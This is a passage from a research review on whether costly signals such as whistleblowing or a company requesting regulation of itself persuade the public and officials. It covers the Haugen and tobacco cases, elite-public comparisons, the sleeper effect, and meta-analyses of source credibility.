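Days after Frances Haugen testified about Facebook, 59% of Americans thought her claims were true, according to Leger's *Facebook, the Whistleblower Claims and the Outage* (2021). But support for more regulation of major technology companies fell from 56% in April 2021 to 44% a year later, according to Pew's *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S.* (2022). It fell most among conservative Republicans (from 59% to 35%), but also fell among liberal Democrats (from 70% to 58%).

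Haugen probably didn't cause that decline. Pew asked about technology companies in general, and 92% of Republicans in 2022 thought that social media sites probably censored political views, which may have made them wary of regulation by a Democratic government. Support might have fallen further without her. Still, the figures show no lasting gain in support for the cause she gave up her career to advance.

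Berezin's *Regulating Facebook* describes a November 2021 experiment that tested how easily opponents could weaken Haugen's influence. Grow Progress, a firm that measures the effect of political messages, ran it on 1,199 Americans. Some read a message that called Haugen a partisan activist who had donated to left-wing Democrats, and urged Congress to reject her proposals. Support for regulating Facebook was 10 points lower in that group than among people who had read an unrelated message. The gap was 20 points among Trump voters, and there was no real difference among Biden voters.

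With about 200 people in each group, a gap of 10 points is close to the smallest that would be statistically significant. The message also combined an attack on Haugen with an argument against regulation, so either could have caused the effect. Among Trump voters, a reply from a Republican senator reversed the loss, as research on politicians would predict, but so did a reply that named no speaker and accused Facebook of breaking the law.

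The Senate subcommittee's leaders introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022 in response to the hearing. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In October 2023, dozens of states sued Facebook's parent company, accusing it of harming young users.

### Documents, officials and delay

In each of these cases, insiders supplied documents that others could check, and someone in government was willing to use them. The speakers' weaknesses therefore mattered less than the experiments might suggest. LeBow had contradicted himself under oath, Wigand had reason to resent his employer, and most Americans wanted Snowden in court, but the documents were just as informative whoever supplied them.

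Even so, the law took years to change. The table dates each case from the first major leak.

| Case | First major leak | Who used the documents | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1994 | State attorneys general | National settlement, 1998 | 4 years |
| NSA | 2013 | Congress and federal courts | End of bulk telephone collection, 2015 | 2 years |
| Facebook | 2021 | Senators and state attorneys general | No federal law by the end of 2024 | More than 3 years |

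Because of the delay, early polls are a poor guide to a whistleblower's eventual influence, and other events have time to affect the outcome. Tobacco companies faced only a handful of state lawsuits in 1994 but dozens by 1998.

An accurate, detailed warning can also fail if no official is willing to act on it. In May 2000, Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, gave the SEC evidence that Bernard Madoff was running a fraudulent investment scheme. He reported his concerns five times over about nine years, and by his account, quoted by Call and colleagues, nobody listened until it was far too late. The authorities arrested Madoff in December 2008, after he confessed to his sons and they reported him.

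## Do officials and experts respond to costly signals as the public does?

Officials seem to interpret costly signals much as the public does, although the evidence is limited. Experts on a subject are harder to persuade. The public and officials may differ most when a company asks for stricter rules on itself, because legislators have good reason to ask which of its competitors the rules would hurt.

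Harry Markopolos might have stopped Madoff years earlier by convincing a few people at the SEC. Political scientists call such people elites, people with unusual influence over what governments do, such as legislators, civil servants and military officers. A company's warning also has to convince advisers who brief ministers, investors who can sell their shares, journalists who decide how to report it and scientists who can judge whether the danger is real.

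Officials and experts usually know more than the average voter. A toxicologist who has read the studies on a solvent learns little from a manufacturer's decision to withdraw it, because she already has better evidence. Officials deal with lobbyists constantly, so they have more practice looking for motives. They also have more to lose from a mistake, since a minister who leaves a dangerous product on sale may have to resign. A careful official should dismiss a sacrifice that secretly benefits the company, but one that passes her checks should impress her more than it impresses someone who read only the headline.

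### How politicians read threats

The best tests on politicians concern foreign threats. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, questioned members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, as well as ordinary citizens. Both groups took sunk costs and tied hands as signs of resolve. The politicians' answers varied considerably with their general outlook on foreign policy, but not with their military or political experience. Two politicians could therefore see the same sacrifice and disagree about what it meant because they already disagreed about foreign policy.

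In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2019), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo found that elite decision makers interpreted costly signals much as the American public did. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary many features of each case at once to see which ones affect people's judgments. Ordinary citizens paid most attention to a country's capabilities, stakes, signals and past behavior. Both groups thought democracies less resolved than autocracies, although an influential theory predicts the opposite.

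An official's knowledge should matter more when she judges a company's warning, because she must then decide whether the company is right as well as sincere.

### When elites and the public take the same test

In 2022, Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, compared political elites with ordinary people on a larger scale, using 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both. A treatment is whatever the researcher changes, such as the speaker's name or the size of a threat. About eight of the 162 comparisons would look significant by chance even if the two groups never differed. After correcting for this, Kertzer found a significant difference in only 19, or 12%.

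Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, reexamined the same experiments after dropping 23 treatments, such as placebos and nonpolitical questions, and combining similar treatments within a study. The overall pattern held, but few of the treatments had significantly affected anyone. If a treatment affects neither officials nor citizens, their similar responses don't show that the two groups think alike.

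| Treatments compared | Number | Share in which elites and the public differed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Kertzer counted them | 162 | 12% |
| After dropping some and combining others | 90 | 23% |
| Only those that significantly affected the public | 28 | 43% |
| Only those that significantly affected elites | 30 | 63% |

The true share is probably between the top and bottom rows. The 63% is likely too high, because selecting treatments with a significant effect on elites favours cases in which chance exaggerated the elites' response, and so also the gap. The 12% is likely too low because samples of elites are small (the Knesset, for instance, has only 120 seats).

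Suppose researchers test a warning on 1,000 citizens and 100 officials, and tell half of each group that the speaker made a large sacrifice to give it. If knowing this makes the warning more persuasive to citizens by a *d* of 0.2 but has no effect on officials, the researchers would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the difference. Experiments of this size can therefore rule out a very large difference between officials and the public, but not the possibility that a sacrifice impresses officials somewhat less.

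Kertzer also compared the foreign-policy opinions of 5,741 elites and 20,479 members of the public, using 12 waves of surveys between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' opinions ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years. After he adjusted for the groups' demographic make-up, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap therefore reflects who becomes an official rather than what officials learn on the job, so citizens with similar backgrounds to officials may be a reasonable substitute for them in studies.

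Elites seem to be no less partisan than the public. In five experiments, Curtis Bram found that local politicians and state legislators were about as willing as ordinary people to entrench their own party's power. So elites, too, may well find an unwelcome warning more persuasive when it comes from their own side.

### Committees and advisers

Officials rarely decide alone, and groups may be harder to persuade than individuals. Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Marcus Holmes (2025) had people judge an adversary's resolve either individually or in groups. The groups initially thought the adversary more resolved than individuals did, but changed their minds less when they received new information, including costly signals. If the same is true of warnings, a company's sacrifice will have less effect after a committee has formed its view of the danger than before the committee meets.

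Advisers also matter. Kertzer and three colleagues studied 2,685 discussions of foreign policy between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated the debate, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after the researchers allowed for his own views. In the Knesset study, politicians' general outlook also affected how they read signals, so a minister whose advisers are sceptical of regulation may never hear the more generous interpretation of a company's sacrifice.

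A warning could also reach officials through voters, but officials can misjudge what voters think. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Kertzer and four colleagues, compared surveys of 4,852 foreign-policy elites with surveys of 13,687 members of the public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it really was. In an experiment, they also underestimated how much people respond to cues from international organisations. A warning might therefore change public opinion without officials noticing.

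### Do officials change their minds?

Other researchers have given officials evidence that involved no sacrifice by the speaker and measured how far their beliefs moved. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, questioned 400 people, most at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops or headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level government staff, and the rest were researchers or aid-agency staff. Participants estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, would raise school enrolment, and said how sure they were. They then saw results from hypothetical new studies and estimated again.

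In theory, a person should move a fraction *k* of the way from her old estimate to the new result:

*k* = *p*² / (*p*² + *e*²)

Here *p* is the uncertainty in an official's old estimate and *e* is the uncertainty in the new result, both as standard deviations. Suppose she expects enrolment to rise by 5 points, and a study with an *e* of 2 finds a rise of only 1. If her *p* is 2, *k* is 0.5 and she should now expect 3 points. If she is surer of her estimate, with a *p* of 1, *k* is 0.2 and she should expect 4.2.

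Policymakers were more certain of their estimates than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. That certainty should have made them revise their estimates less, but they revised them about as much as workers recruited online did. Researchers and aid-agency staff revised theirs by about 0.15 less on the scale of *k*. People familiar with the subject also generally revised theirs less. This evidence suggests that policymakers respond to new results as the public does, and that subject knowledge, rather than public office, makes people revise their estimates less.

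Vivalt and Coville also found that people changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news, and gave too little weight to how precise the results were. They detected no significant differences between the professions in these biases, but with only about 85 policymakers they could easily have missed some. A warning is bad news for an official who has backed a product, so she may respond too little to it. But "good news" in the experiment meant that a programme worked better than expected, not that a product was safe.

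People gave more weight to a study's precision when they saw the number of participants than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. So a company that wants officials to weigh its evidence properly should probably say how many tests it ran.

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials in Brazil, mainly mayors, to estimate how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores. The officials could then learn the result of one real study, for which they were willing to pay about $36 on average out of an allowance from the researchers. On average they moved their estimates towards the result, and further if the study was large, but about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials treated good and bad news differently, though they could have missed a modest difference.

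They then tested whether research changes policy. At a convention attended by 1,818 mayors, they randomly invited about half to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of towns whose mayors were not invited were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points, which implies that being invited raised it by about 4 points on average.

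The presenter sacrificed nothing, so officials can evidently act on a message when the speaker gives up very little, if they trust the source and the advice is useful. But reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, and nobody lobbies against them. It is much harder for an official to act on a warning that calls for restrictions on a large industry. Lior Sheffer and colleagues, in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), found that politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more inclined than other people to stick with the status quo, and to commit further to something they had already paid for. A government that has spent heavily on an industry may therefore be slow to accept that its products are dangerous.

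### When a company asks for rules on itself

Whether a company is really acting against its own interest when it asks for stricter regulation depends on how the rules would affect its competitors. A coal-fired power station emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity, and a gas-fired one about 0.4 tonnes. A carbon price of $50 a tonne adds about $50 per megawatt-hour to the cost of coal power and $20 to the cost of gas power. A company that sells gas pays more but gains an advantage of about $30 per megawatt-hour over coal. A legislator who does this calculation learns little from the company's support for a carbon price about how worried it is about the climate.

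Many firms and trade associations from carbon-intensive industries support carbon pricing, according to Climate Policy's *Politics of carbon pricing* (2020). Jonas Meckling writes in *Corporate Policy Preferences in the EU and the US* that in the years after the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, European companies largely accepted mandatory controls, while American ones promoted voluntary commitments. In early 2007, however, the heads of major American corporations joined environmental groups to call for cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit.

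People disagree about what such support means. Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, objected that scholars had assumed companies prefer market-based regulation to the status quo. A company that would prefer no rules may still endorse mild ones, for example because it expects a regulator to impose stricter ones. *A Snowball's Chance in Hell?* (Cambridge University Press) argues instead that oil companies' support is probably sincere, because a carbon price would let their gas businesses take customers from coal.

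A company that expects to profit should keep pushing until the law passes, while one that is only avoiding something worse should lose interest when the threat recedes. But neither motive requires the company to think climate change is dangerous, so a legislator who accepts either explanation may learn nothing about the danger from the company's support.

European industry has given legislators further reason for suspicion. *Market responses to global governance* argues that some heavy polluters support international climate agreements because they can get their own governments to water down the resulting policies, and even profit from them. The European Union gave its industries free emission permits, on the grounds that they might otherwise move production abroad, and is now replacing that protection with a charge on the carbon in imports. According to Carbon Market Watch's *Climate hypocrisy*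 (2025), industries want to keep the free permits as well, so that foreign producers would pay for their pollution while European ones mostly would not. Carbon Market Watch is a campaign group that takes a side in this dispute, but legislators can check what companies have asked for.

The details of the regulation a company supports are a better test than its support for regulation in general. A gas company that backs a carbon price may simply want to win customers from coal. If it also backs a charge on the methane that leaks from its own wells, it is accepting a cost that would help its coal competitors.

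### When self-interested support still helps

A company's support can be useful to legislators who doubt its sincerity. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products. Philip Morris supported the law, while its main rivals opposed it and complained that limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris, the market leader. They may have been right, but Philip Morris was no longer lobbying against the law. Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency, and most of them already wanted to regulate tobacco, so Philip Morris didn't need to convince them that smoking was dangerous.

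Industry support was not enough to get cap-and-trade through Congress. The House of Representatives passed a bill 219 to 212 in June 2009, after its sponsors agreed to give away most of the permits at first, but the Senate never voted on it. Many other companies opposed the bill, as did nearly all Republicans. In Europe, where companies had largely accepted mandatory controls, emissions trading began in 2005, with free permits for industry. Corporate support seems to help most when legislators already want to act and the company can weaken the opposition, and the company often gets easier terms in return.

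## How long does persuasion by a credible source last?

Roughly half of a trusted speaker's effect on opinion is gone within a few weeks. The effects of arguments that people have thought about seem to last longer than the effects of trust in the speaker, although those can last too if people keep thinking of the speaker.

How long persuasion lasts matters because governments often take years to act on a warning, as they did with tobacco. A warning that changes many minds at first may have little influence left by the time a legislature votes.

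### The Yale students a month later

Hovland and Weiss asked students for their opinions a third time four weeks after the students had read the articles on antihistamines, submarines, steel and cinemas. The table shows the percentage of readers who had moved towards the article's position since before the experiment, minus the percentage who had moved away. The four-week figures come from adding the later changes to the earlier ones.

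| Topic | Trusted source, right after | Trusted source, four weeks later | Distrusted source, right after | Distrusted source, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | 23 | 16 | 13 | 20 |
| Atomic submarines | 36 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Steel shortage | 23 | 11 | −4 | 12 |
| Future of cinemas | 13 | 3 | 17 | 10 |
| All topics | 23 | 12 | 7 | 14 |

The effect of the trusted sources fell by almost half, while that of the distrusted sources doubled, so the two ended up about equal. The figures for single topics come from only 25 to 36 readers each, but the overall change is unlikely to be due to chance.

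Students forgot the facts at about the same rate whichever source they had read. Four weeks later they averaged 2.58 correct answers out of four for the trusted sources and 2.67 for the distrusted ones, compared with about 3.3 for both at first. So better memory of the distrusted articles doesn't explain why those articles gained ground.

Hovland had seen something similar during the Second World War. The opinions of soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film differed more from those of other soldiers after nine weeks than after five days. He and his colleagues called this delayed gain the sleeper effect, and guessed that the soldiers had forgotten where the material came from but remembered what it said.

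The Yale results didn't fit that guess well, because more than half of the students could still name the source after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people can remember both the article and its source, but stop connecting them. A reader who is asked about submarines a month later may recall the argument without thinking of *Pravda*, though she would name *Pravda* if asked who wrote it.

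The experiment had no group that read nothing, so some of the change could have come from the news that month. It also couldn't show whether trust had made some sources more persuasive or distrust had made others less persuasive.

### Reminding people who said it

If people stop connecting a message with its source, a reminder of the source should restore the credible speaker's advantage. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953. Pupils heard a recorded talk in favour of treating young offenders leniently. Some believed the speaker was a juvenile court judge. Others believed he was facing a drugs charge and so, like Walster's criminal, had an obvious interest in leniency. Three weeks later, half of the pupils heard the speaker's introduction again before giving their opinions.

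The judge had lost his advantage among pupils who were not reminded, but the reminder restored it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, calculated how agreement with the distrusted speaker changed over the three weeks. It rose by a *d* of 0.11 among pupils who were not reminded and fell by 0.21 among those who were. Either change could be due to chance, but both fit the theory.

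Reminding people of the source therefore helps a speaker they trust and hurts one they don't. A newspaper that mentions a chemical company's old warning will usually name the company, and readers who dislike the company may then reject the warning again.

### When distrust wears off

For decades psychologists doubted that the sleeper effect was real. In 1974 Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald tested it seven times on 656 people. The gap in persuasiveness between trusted and distrusted speakers narrowed over time, but the distrusted speakers didn't become more persuasive. A narrowing gap is easier to produce, because it only requires the trusted speaker's influence to fade.

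In 1978, Charles Gruder and his colleagues set out three conditions for a true gain. The arguments must be persuasive on their own, the reason to doubt them must cancel their effect at first, and people must stop taking that reason into account while the arguments still have some effect. Suppose a message would move an audience 5 points on a 100-point scale, but a note that it is false moves them 5 points back. If 60% of the message's effect and 20% of the note's effect remain after six weeks, opinion will have moved 3 − 1 = 2 points towards the message, though nobody has heard anything new.

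*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments on when the sleeper effect occurs. In most of them, students read short arguments on a computer, on topics such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and gave their opinions in the same session. The effect appeared inconsistently. It was clearest in a repeat of Gruder's experiment, in which students read an article against a four-day working week and gave their opinions again six weeks later. Agreement rose by a *d* of 0.30 when the note discrediting the article came after it, but fell by 0.08 when the note came first.

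Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that a message and the reason to doubt it act like two opposing messages whose effects fade at different speeds. What people learn first tends to last longer, so a reason for doubt fades sooner when they learn it after the message.

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. The first follow-up came an average of 18 days after the message. The table gives the effect sizes (*d*) soon after the message and at the first follow-up.

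| Comparison | Soon after | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Message from a trusted speaker, compared with no message | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Message alone, compared with no message | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Message with a reason to doubt it, compared with no message | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Trusted speaker, compared with a reason to doubt | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The trusted speaker kept 48% of his effect. The rows come from different sets of experiments, so they don't add up exactly. The last row compares the two speakers directly and shows that about half of the trusted speaker's advantage remained at the follow-up. The first and third rows suggest that none remained, but they cover far fewer experiments. About half is therefore a better estimate than the complete disappearance at Yale.

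A message from a trusted speaker was also hardly more persuasive than one with no named speaker, either at first or later. Distrust seems to have reduced persuasion more than trust increased it, as in the experiments with biased, neutral and reluctant speakers.

Agreement with the doubted messages rose by an average of 0.08 between the two measurements, but it rose by the same amount among people who had received no message. There was a real gain only when the reason to doubt came after the message and people were able and willing to think about the message, because they had read it more than once, knew the subject or had something at stake. In those cases agreement rose by 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.36).

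Even that figure is probably too high for a distrusted speaker, because many of the experiments behind it used a note saying that the message was false. Across all the experiments, agreement rose by 0.22 after such notes but by only 0.02 when the reason to doubt was the speaker. When people learned who the speaker was only after reading the message, the rise was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.21. Readers of ordinary news reports usually learn who is speaking at the start, so a company that the public distrusts shouldn't count on its warning becoming more persuasive with time.

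### Arguments last longer than cues

The elaboration likelihood model is another explanation of why persuasion fades. Under this model, people who think through the arguments should keep their new opinion, because they can remember their reasons for it. People who agree only because the speaker seemed honest should lose their new opinion once they stop thinking about the speaker.

People with more at stake seem to rely more on arguments. Chaiken (1980) found that when readers felt involved, the number of arguments in a message affected their opinions and the speaker's likeability did not. Two other studies suggest that thinking also affects how long the effect of arguments lasts. Mazursky and Schul (1988) showed people an advertisement for a new car, followed by a note discrediting it. People instructed to imagine driving the car and write down their thoughts about the arguments liked the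 car more as time passed (a *d* of 0.59), while those without these instructions liked it slightly less (−0.26). Priester et al. (1999) found a similar pattern for people who enjoy effortful thinking (0.61) and people who don't (−0.17), but with so few participants that neither change was statistically significant.

The explanation also fits the sleeper effect, which requires the arguments to keep persuading people after their doubts about the speaker fade. The two theories differ mainly in what they predict for a trusted speaker. If trust is only a cue, the influence a speaker gains from it should disappear quickly, however impressive he was.

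Suppose two warnings about a solvent each raise concern by 10 points. In the first, 8 points come from the evidence and 2 from trust in the company that withdrew the product. In the second, 2 come from the evidence and 8 from trust. A poll taken the next day would show no difference between them. But if 60% of the effect of evidence and 20% of the effect of trust remain after a month, the first warning still raises concern by 5.2 points and the second by only 2.8.

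When a speaker argues against his own interest, some listeners seem to just take his word for it. If so, he may persuade them in the less durable way, unless he also gives them evidence to think about. This is only an inference, because no experiment described so far measured opinions weeks after a speaker gave a warning against his own interest.

Albarracín et al. (2017) reported two experiments in which weak messages from credible speakers became more persuasive over time when people had paid attention to the speaker rather than the arguments. These people apparently forgot how poor the arguments were and based their opinions on what they remembered of the speaker.

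Hovland and Weiss (1951) deliberately chose sources who could plausibly have taken either side. They expected no sleeper effect when a speaker is so closely tied to a position that people think of him whenever the issue comes up. A cigarette company that admits smoking kills is a good example, since the admission is hard to remember without remembering who made it. A warning known mainly for who gave it could therefore last, but its influence would depend on the speaker's reputation. If people later decided that the company had acted for profit, they would have few other reasons to keep believing the warning.

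### Newer measurements and later replies

Most of the classic experiments used small groups of students, and the groups that had reason to doubt the message typically numbered 27. More recent studies have followed far more people.

Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion articles or none. Reading an article moved opinion on its subject by about half a point on a 7-point scale, and a clear effect remained a month later. The articles persuaded a sample of elites too, though somewhat less than the public. Opinion articles consist largely of arguments, so the result is consistent with the idea that the effects of arguments last, but the experiment didn't vary who wrote the articles.

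Other recent results are less encouraging. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

If those figures applied to a warning that raised the share of people worried about a product from 40% to 50%, about 44% would be worried after a month. If the warning kept half of its effect, as the trusted speakers' messages did, the share would be 45%. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is too large to distinguish 44% from 45%.

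None of these experiments showed people a direct reply to the message, but real warnings usually draw one. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2022), in *Time and Skeptical Opinion Content Erode the Effects of Science Coverage on Climate Beliefs and Attitudes*, surveyed Americans four times, with 2,898 people completing the last survey. Articles about climate science at first made people's beliefs more accurate and increased support for government action, including among Republicans. Both effects faded over time. Opinion articles by sceptics weakened them further, but news stories about the parties' disagreement over climate change did not.

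Coverage of a quarrel about a warning may do little damage, while an article that gives readers a reason to doubt the warning can undo its effect. The theory behind the sleeper effect suggests that the influence of the sceptical articles might also fade, because they came later. But industries have the money to repeat their criticism, and a company that issues one warning and then falls silent leaves that criticism unanswered.

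### A warning that continues

Unlike a single speech, a company's halt to its own work could draw attention repeatedly. If a frontier lab stopped releasing new models, customers would notice the halt each time a competitor released one. If it stopped training them, outsiders would see less, but journalists would probably return to the story whenever the company reported its income or lost staff. Every report would repeat the warning and remind people who gave it, just as the repeated introduction reminded Kelman and Hovland's pupils who had spoken.

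Repeated reports could keep concern raised even if the effect of each one fades. Suppose a report raises concern by 4 points and 40% of any increase remains a month later. A single report's effect would be 1.6 points after one month and 0.6 after two. If a similar report appears every month and works as well as the first, the level of concern just after each report climbs towards 4 / (1 − 0.4), or about 6.7 points above where it started. Between reports, it never falls below 1.6 points above the starting level.

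Later reports may be less effective because people will no longer be surprised. If each is half as effective as the one before, the increase is 4 points after the first report, 3.6 after the second, 2.4 after the third and 1.5 after the fourth. In that case, repetition only slows the decline. How much their effect weakens probably depends on whether the later reports contain new evidence or only the news that the company is still waiting.

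None of the experiments above tested an act that goes on for months, so these are guesses about how the results would carry over to a halt. A halt also has a risk that a speech doesn't. If the company resumes work without explaining what has changed, people may take that as a sign, from the same source that persuaded them, that the danger was never serious.

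## How large and how reliable are source-credibility effects?

Right after a message, a trusted speaker is more persuasive than a distrusted one by an average *d* of roughly 0.35, and by less when people already have an opinion. Older reviews report a much larger effect, mainly because of how they chose their studies. Nobody seems to have pooled the experiments on arguing against interest, so any estimate of that effect is partly guesswork.

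### The pooled estimates

*Source Effects in Communication and Persuasion Research* (Wilson and Sherrell, 1993) reviewed experiments that varied something about the speaker. Among the studies that reported significant results, the speaker explained an average of 9% of the variation in people's responses. The difference between an expert and a non-expert had the largest effect, explaining 16%. These percentages correspond to a *d* of roughly 0.63 and 0.87. *The continued influence effect and situation models*, published in September 2026, still cites the review as the meta-analysis on the subject.

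But leaving out studies that found no significant effect inflates an average. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) covers 54 data sets in which people received a message from either a trusted or a distrusted source. Right after the message, the trusted source had a simple average advantage of *d* = 0.50. Only 20 of the 54 results were clearly significant on their own, and the average for those 20 alone is 0.82.

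Kumkale and colleagues gave larger experiments more weight, which lowered the average to 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.41). A method that allows the true effect to differ between studies gave 0.42. These are better estimates than Wilson and Sherrell's, though they come only from experiments that measured opinions more than once.

Expertise appears to have a smaller effect in recent work. Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of source expertise*, reviewed studies of health claims on social media and found that experts were only about 0.2 more persuasive than ordinary users (on nearly the same scale as *d*). Results varied a lot between studies, and it made no difference whether the expert was a doctor or an institution. The setting may explain part of the drop from 0.87. People scrolling through posts may miss credentials, and a patient can know things about living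 with a disease that a doctor doesn't. A company's sacrifice wouldn't give it this advantage anyway, because it has little bearing on expertise.

### People who already have an opinion

Kumkale and colleagues also compared experiments on familiar controversies, such as gun control, with experiments on subjects people probably had no opinion about, such as an invented product. The table shows the trusted speaker's advantage (*d*) right after the message and about two weeks later.

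| Audience | Right after | Later |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No opinion, much knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Existing opinion, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Existing opinion, much knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

People with no opinion have to form one from whatever is available, and a speaker's reputation is quick to use, while people who already have an opinion can rely on that instead. Among people without an opinion, the speaker's advantage was 0.78 when they met the message once and 0.53 when they met it several times, so repetition seems to help them judge the message for themselves.

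So a credible speaker should gain most by warning of a danger people have never considered. On a subject people have argued about for years, the advantage is closer to 0.3 than to 0.75. Kumkale and colleagues suggest that people who doubt their own opinions, or who want to belong to the speaker's group, may rely on the speaker even when they already have a view.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Of the 25 data sets on new opinions, 23 had fewer than 60 participants in the two groups combined, compared with 4 of the 29 on existing opinions. Journals tend to publish small experiments only when they find large effects, so selective publication could explain part of the gap.

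A larger experiment found a different pattern. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (*When Do Sources Persuade?*, 2022) began with 2,497 Americans and invented a news outlet called 24hr Nation. Some participants read that it had won a prize for independent journalism, and others that it had won an "Ignoble" prize. About a week later, they read a fictitious watchdog's report that either praised or condemned the outlet's standards. This design isolates credibility better than comparing Oppenheimer with *Pravda*, which differed in almost everything.

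The unfavourable information lowered trust in the outlet by about half a point on a five-point scale, and roughly half of the effects on people's view of the outlet remained about six days later. Participants also read opinion articles that the outlet had supposedly published. One supported short-time work, a scheme in which the state makes up part of workers' pay when companies cut their hours. The outlet's credibility made no detectable difference to how persuasive this article was, even though few Americans had strong views on the scheme. On gun control and trade, there was some evidence that credibility made the articles more persuasive, mostly for the conservative arguments.

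Kumkale and colleagues' results predict the opposite. But the experiment was large enough to detect small effects of the articles themselves, and detecting whether an article's effect depends on its source takes many more people. The experiment shows most clearly that researchers can change trust in a source a lot without reliably changing how persuasive the source is.

### When credible speakers do worse

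*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of research and found that credible speakers were usually more persuasive. Under some conditions they were less persuasive, and researchers had studied most of those conditions by varying the message or the audience.

In 1978 Brian Sternthal, Ruby Dholakia and Clark Leavitt found that people who already agreed with a position supported it more strongly after hearing a less credible speaker argue for it than after hearing a more credible one. These people may have felt that their side needed help, and so thought of more arguments themselves. If so, being trusted will help a company less when it warns people who are already worried about a danger.

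Dholakia and Sternthal (1977), in *Highly Credible Sources*, found that a less credible speaker could also be more persuasive when people had their own behaviour to go by. For example, if a woman signs a petition at the request of someone she distrusts, she can't explain her signature by trust in him, so she may conclude that she believes in the cause. This is Kelley's discounting applied to oneself. When people had no such behaviour to interpret, the credible speaker was at least as persuasive.

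Credentials can also clash with other cues. Simmonds and colleagues describe an experiment in which 956 Americans found a TikTok speaker less credible when she was introduced as a clinical psychologist and wore business clothes than when she dressed casually and spoke from a bedroom. In another experiment, with only 63 participants, a doctor's posts were more persuasive than an ordinary user's if the account had many followers, and less persuasive if it had few.

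Findings that depend on such conditions don't always replicate. In *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* (2010), Karmarkar and Tormala reported that experts are more persuasive when they admit uncertainty, and non-experts when they sound certain. They thought the mismatch made people more involved in the message, much as an unexpected position might. In 2024 Erik Løhre and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with 1,018 people. Contrary to the 2010 finding, sounding certain made experts more persuasive (*d* = 0.28). It also helped non-experts slightly, but that difference could be due to chance (*d* = 0.10). The surprise here was in the speaker's tone, not their position, so the result doesn't refute the unexpected-position effect, but it is a reason to want large replications of that effect too.

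### How much results vary

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled evidence from 1,149 studies, with about 280,000 participants, on 30 choices in writing a message, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. They left out studies that varied the speaker, so their results are only an indirect guide to the size of source-credibility effects.

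For the typical choice between two message designs, the better option had an advantage of *r* = 0.10, or a *d* of about 0.2, which O'Keefe and Hoeken compare to a difference of 3 points on an IQ test. They also calculated prediction intervals, the ranges where the result of a new, similar study would probably fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative values, so the option that is better on average could easily be worse in the next study. One-sided and two-sided messages were equally persuasive on average, but in a new study *r* could plausibly be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.27.

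If one option is better by 0.10 on average and results vary as much as they did for a typical choice, that option will still do worse in about one case in five.

O'Keefe and Hoeken tested the common claim that persuasion has large, reliable effects under the right conditions. They examined the conditions researchers had recorded, singly and in pairs. Even the most favourable single condition typically raised *r* by only 0.06, and the most favourable pair by 0.07, and nearly all of the intervals still included zero. They accept that researchers may not have found the right conditions yet.

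Only two choices consistently made messages more persuasive. One was including more evidence (*r* = 0.23, with a prediction interval from 0.04 to 0.40), and the other was a sales trick that confuses people and then rewords the request. A company that wants people to believe its warning can therefore rely more on adding evidence than on most other changes to the message.

A trusted and a distrusted speaker can both be persuasive even if the difference between them is small. Argyle (2025) found a similar pattern among four kinds of AI-written arguments that challenged people's existing views. All four changed attitudes, but arguments that were tailored to the reader or interactive were little more persuasive than a single generic message.

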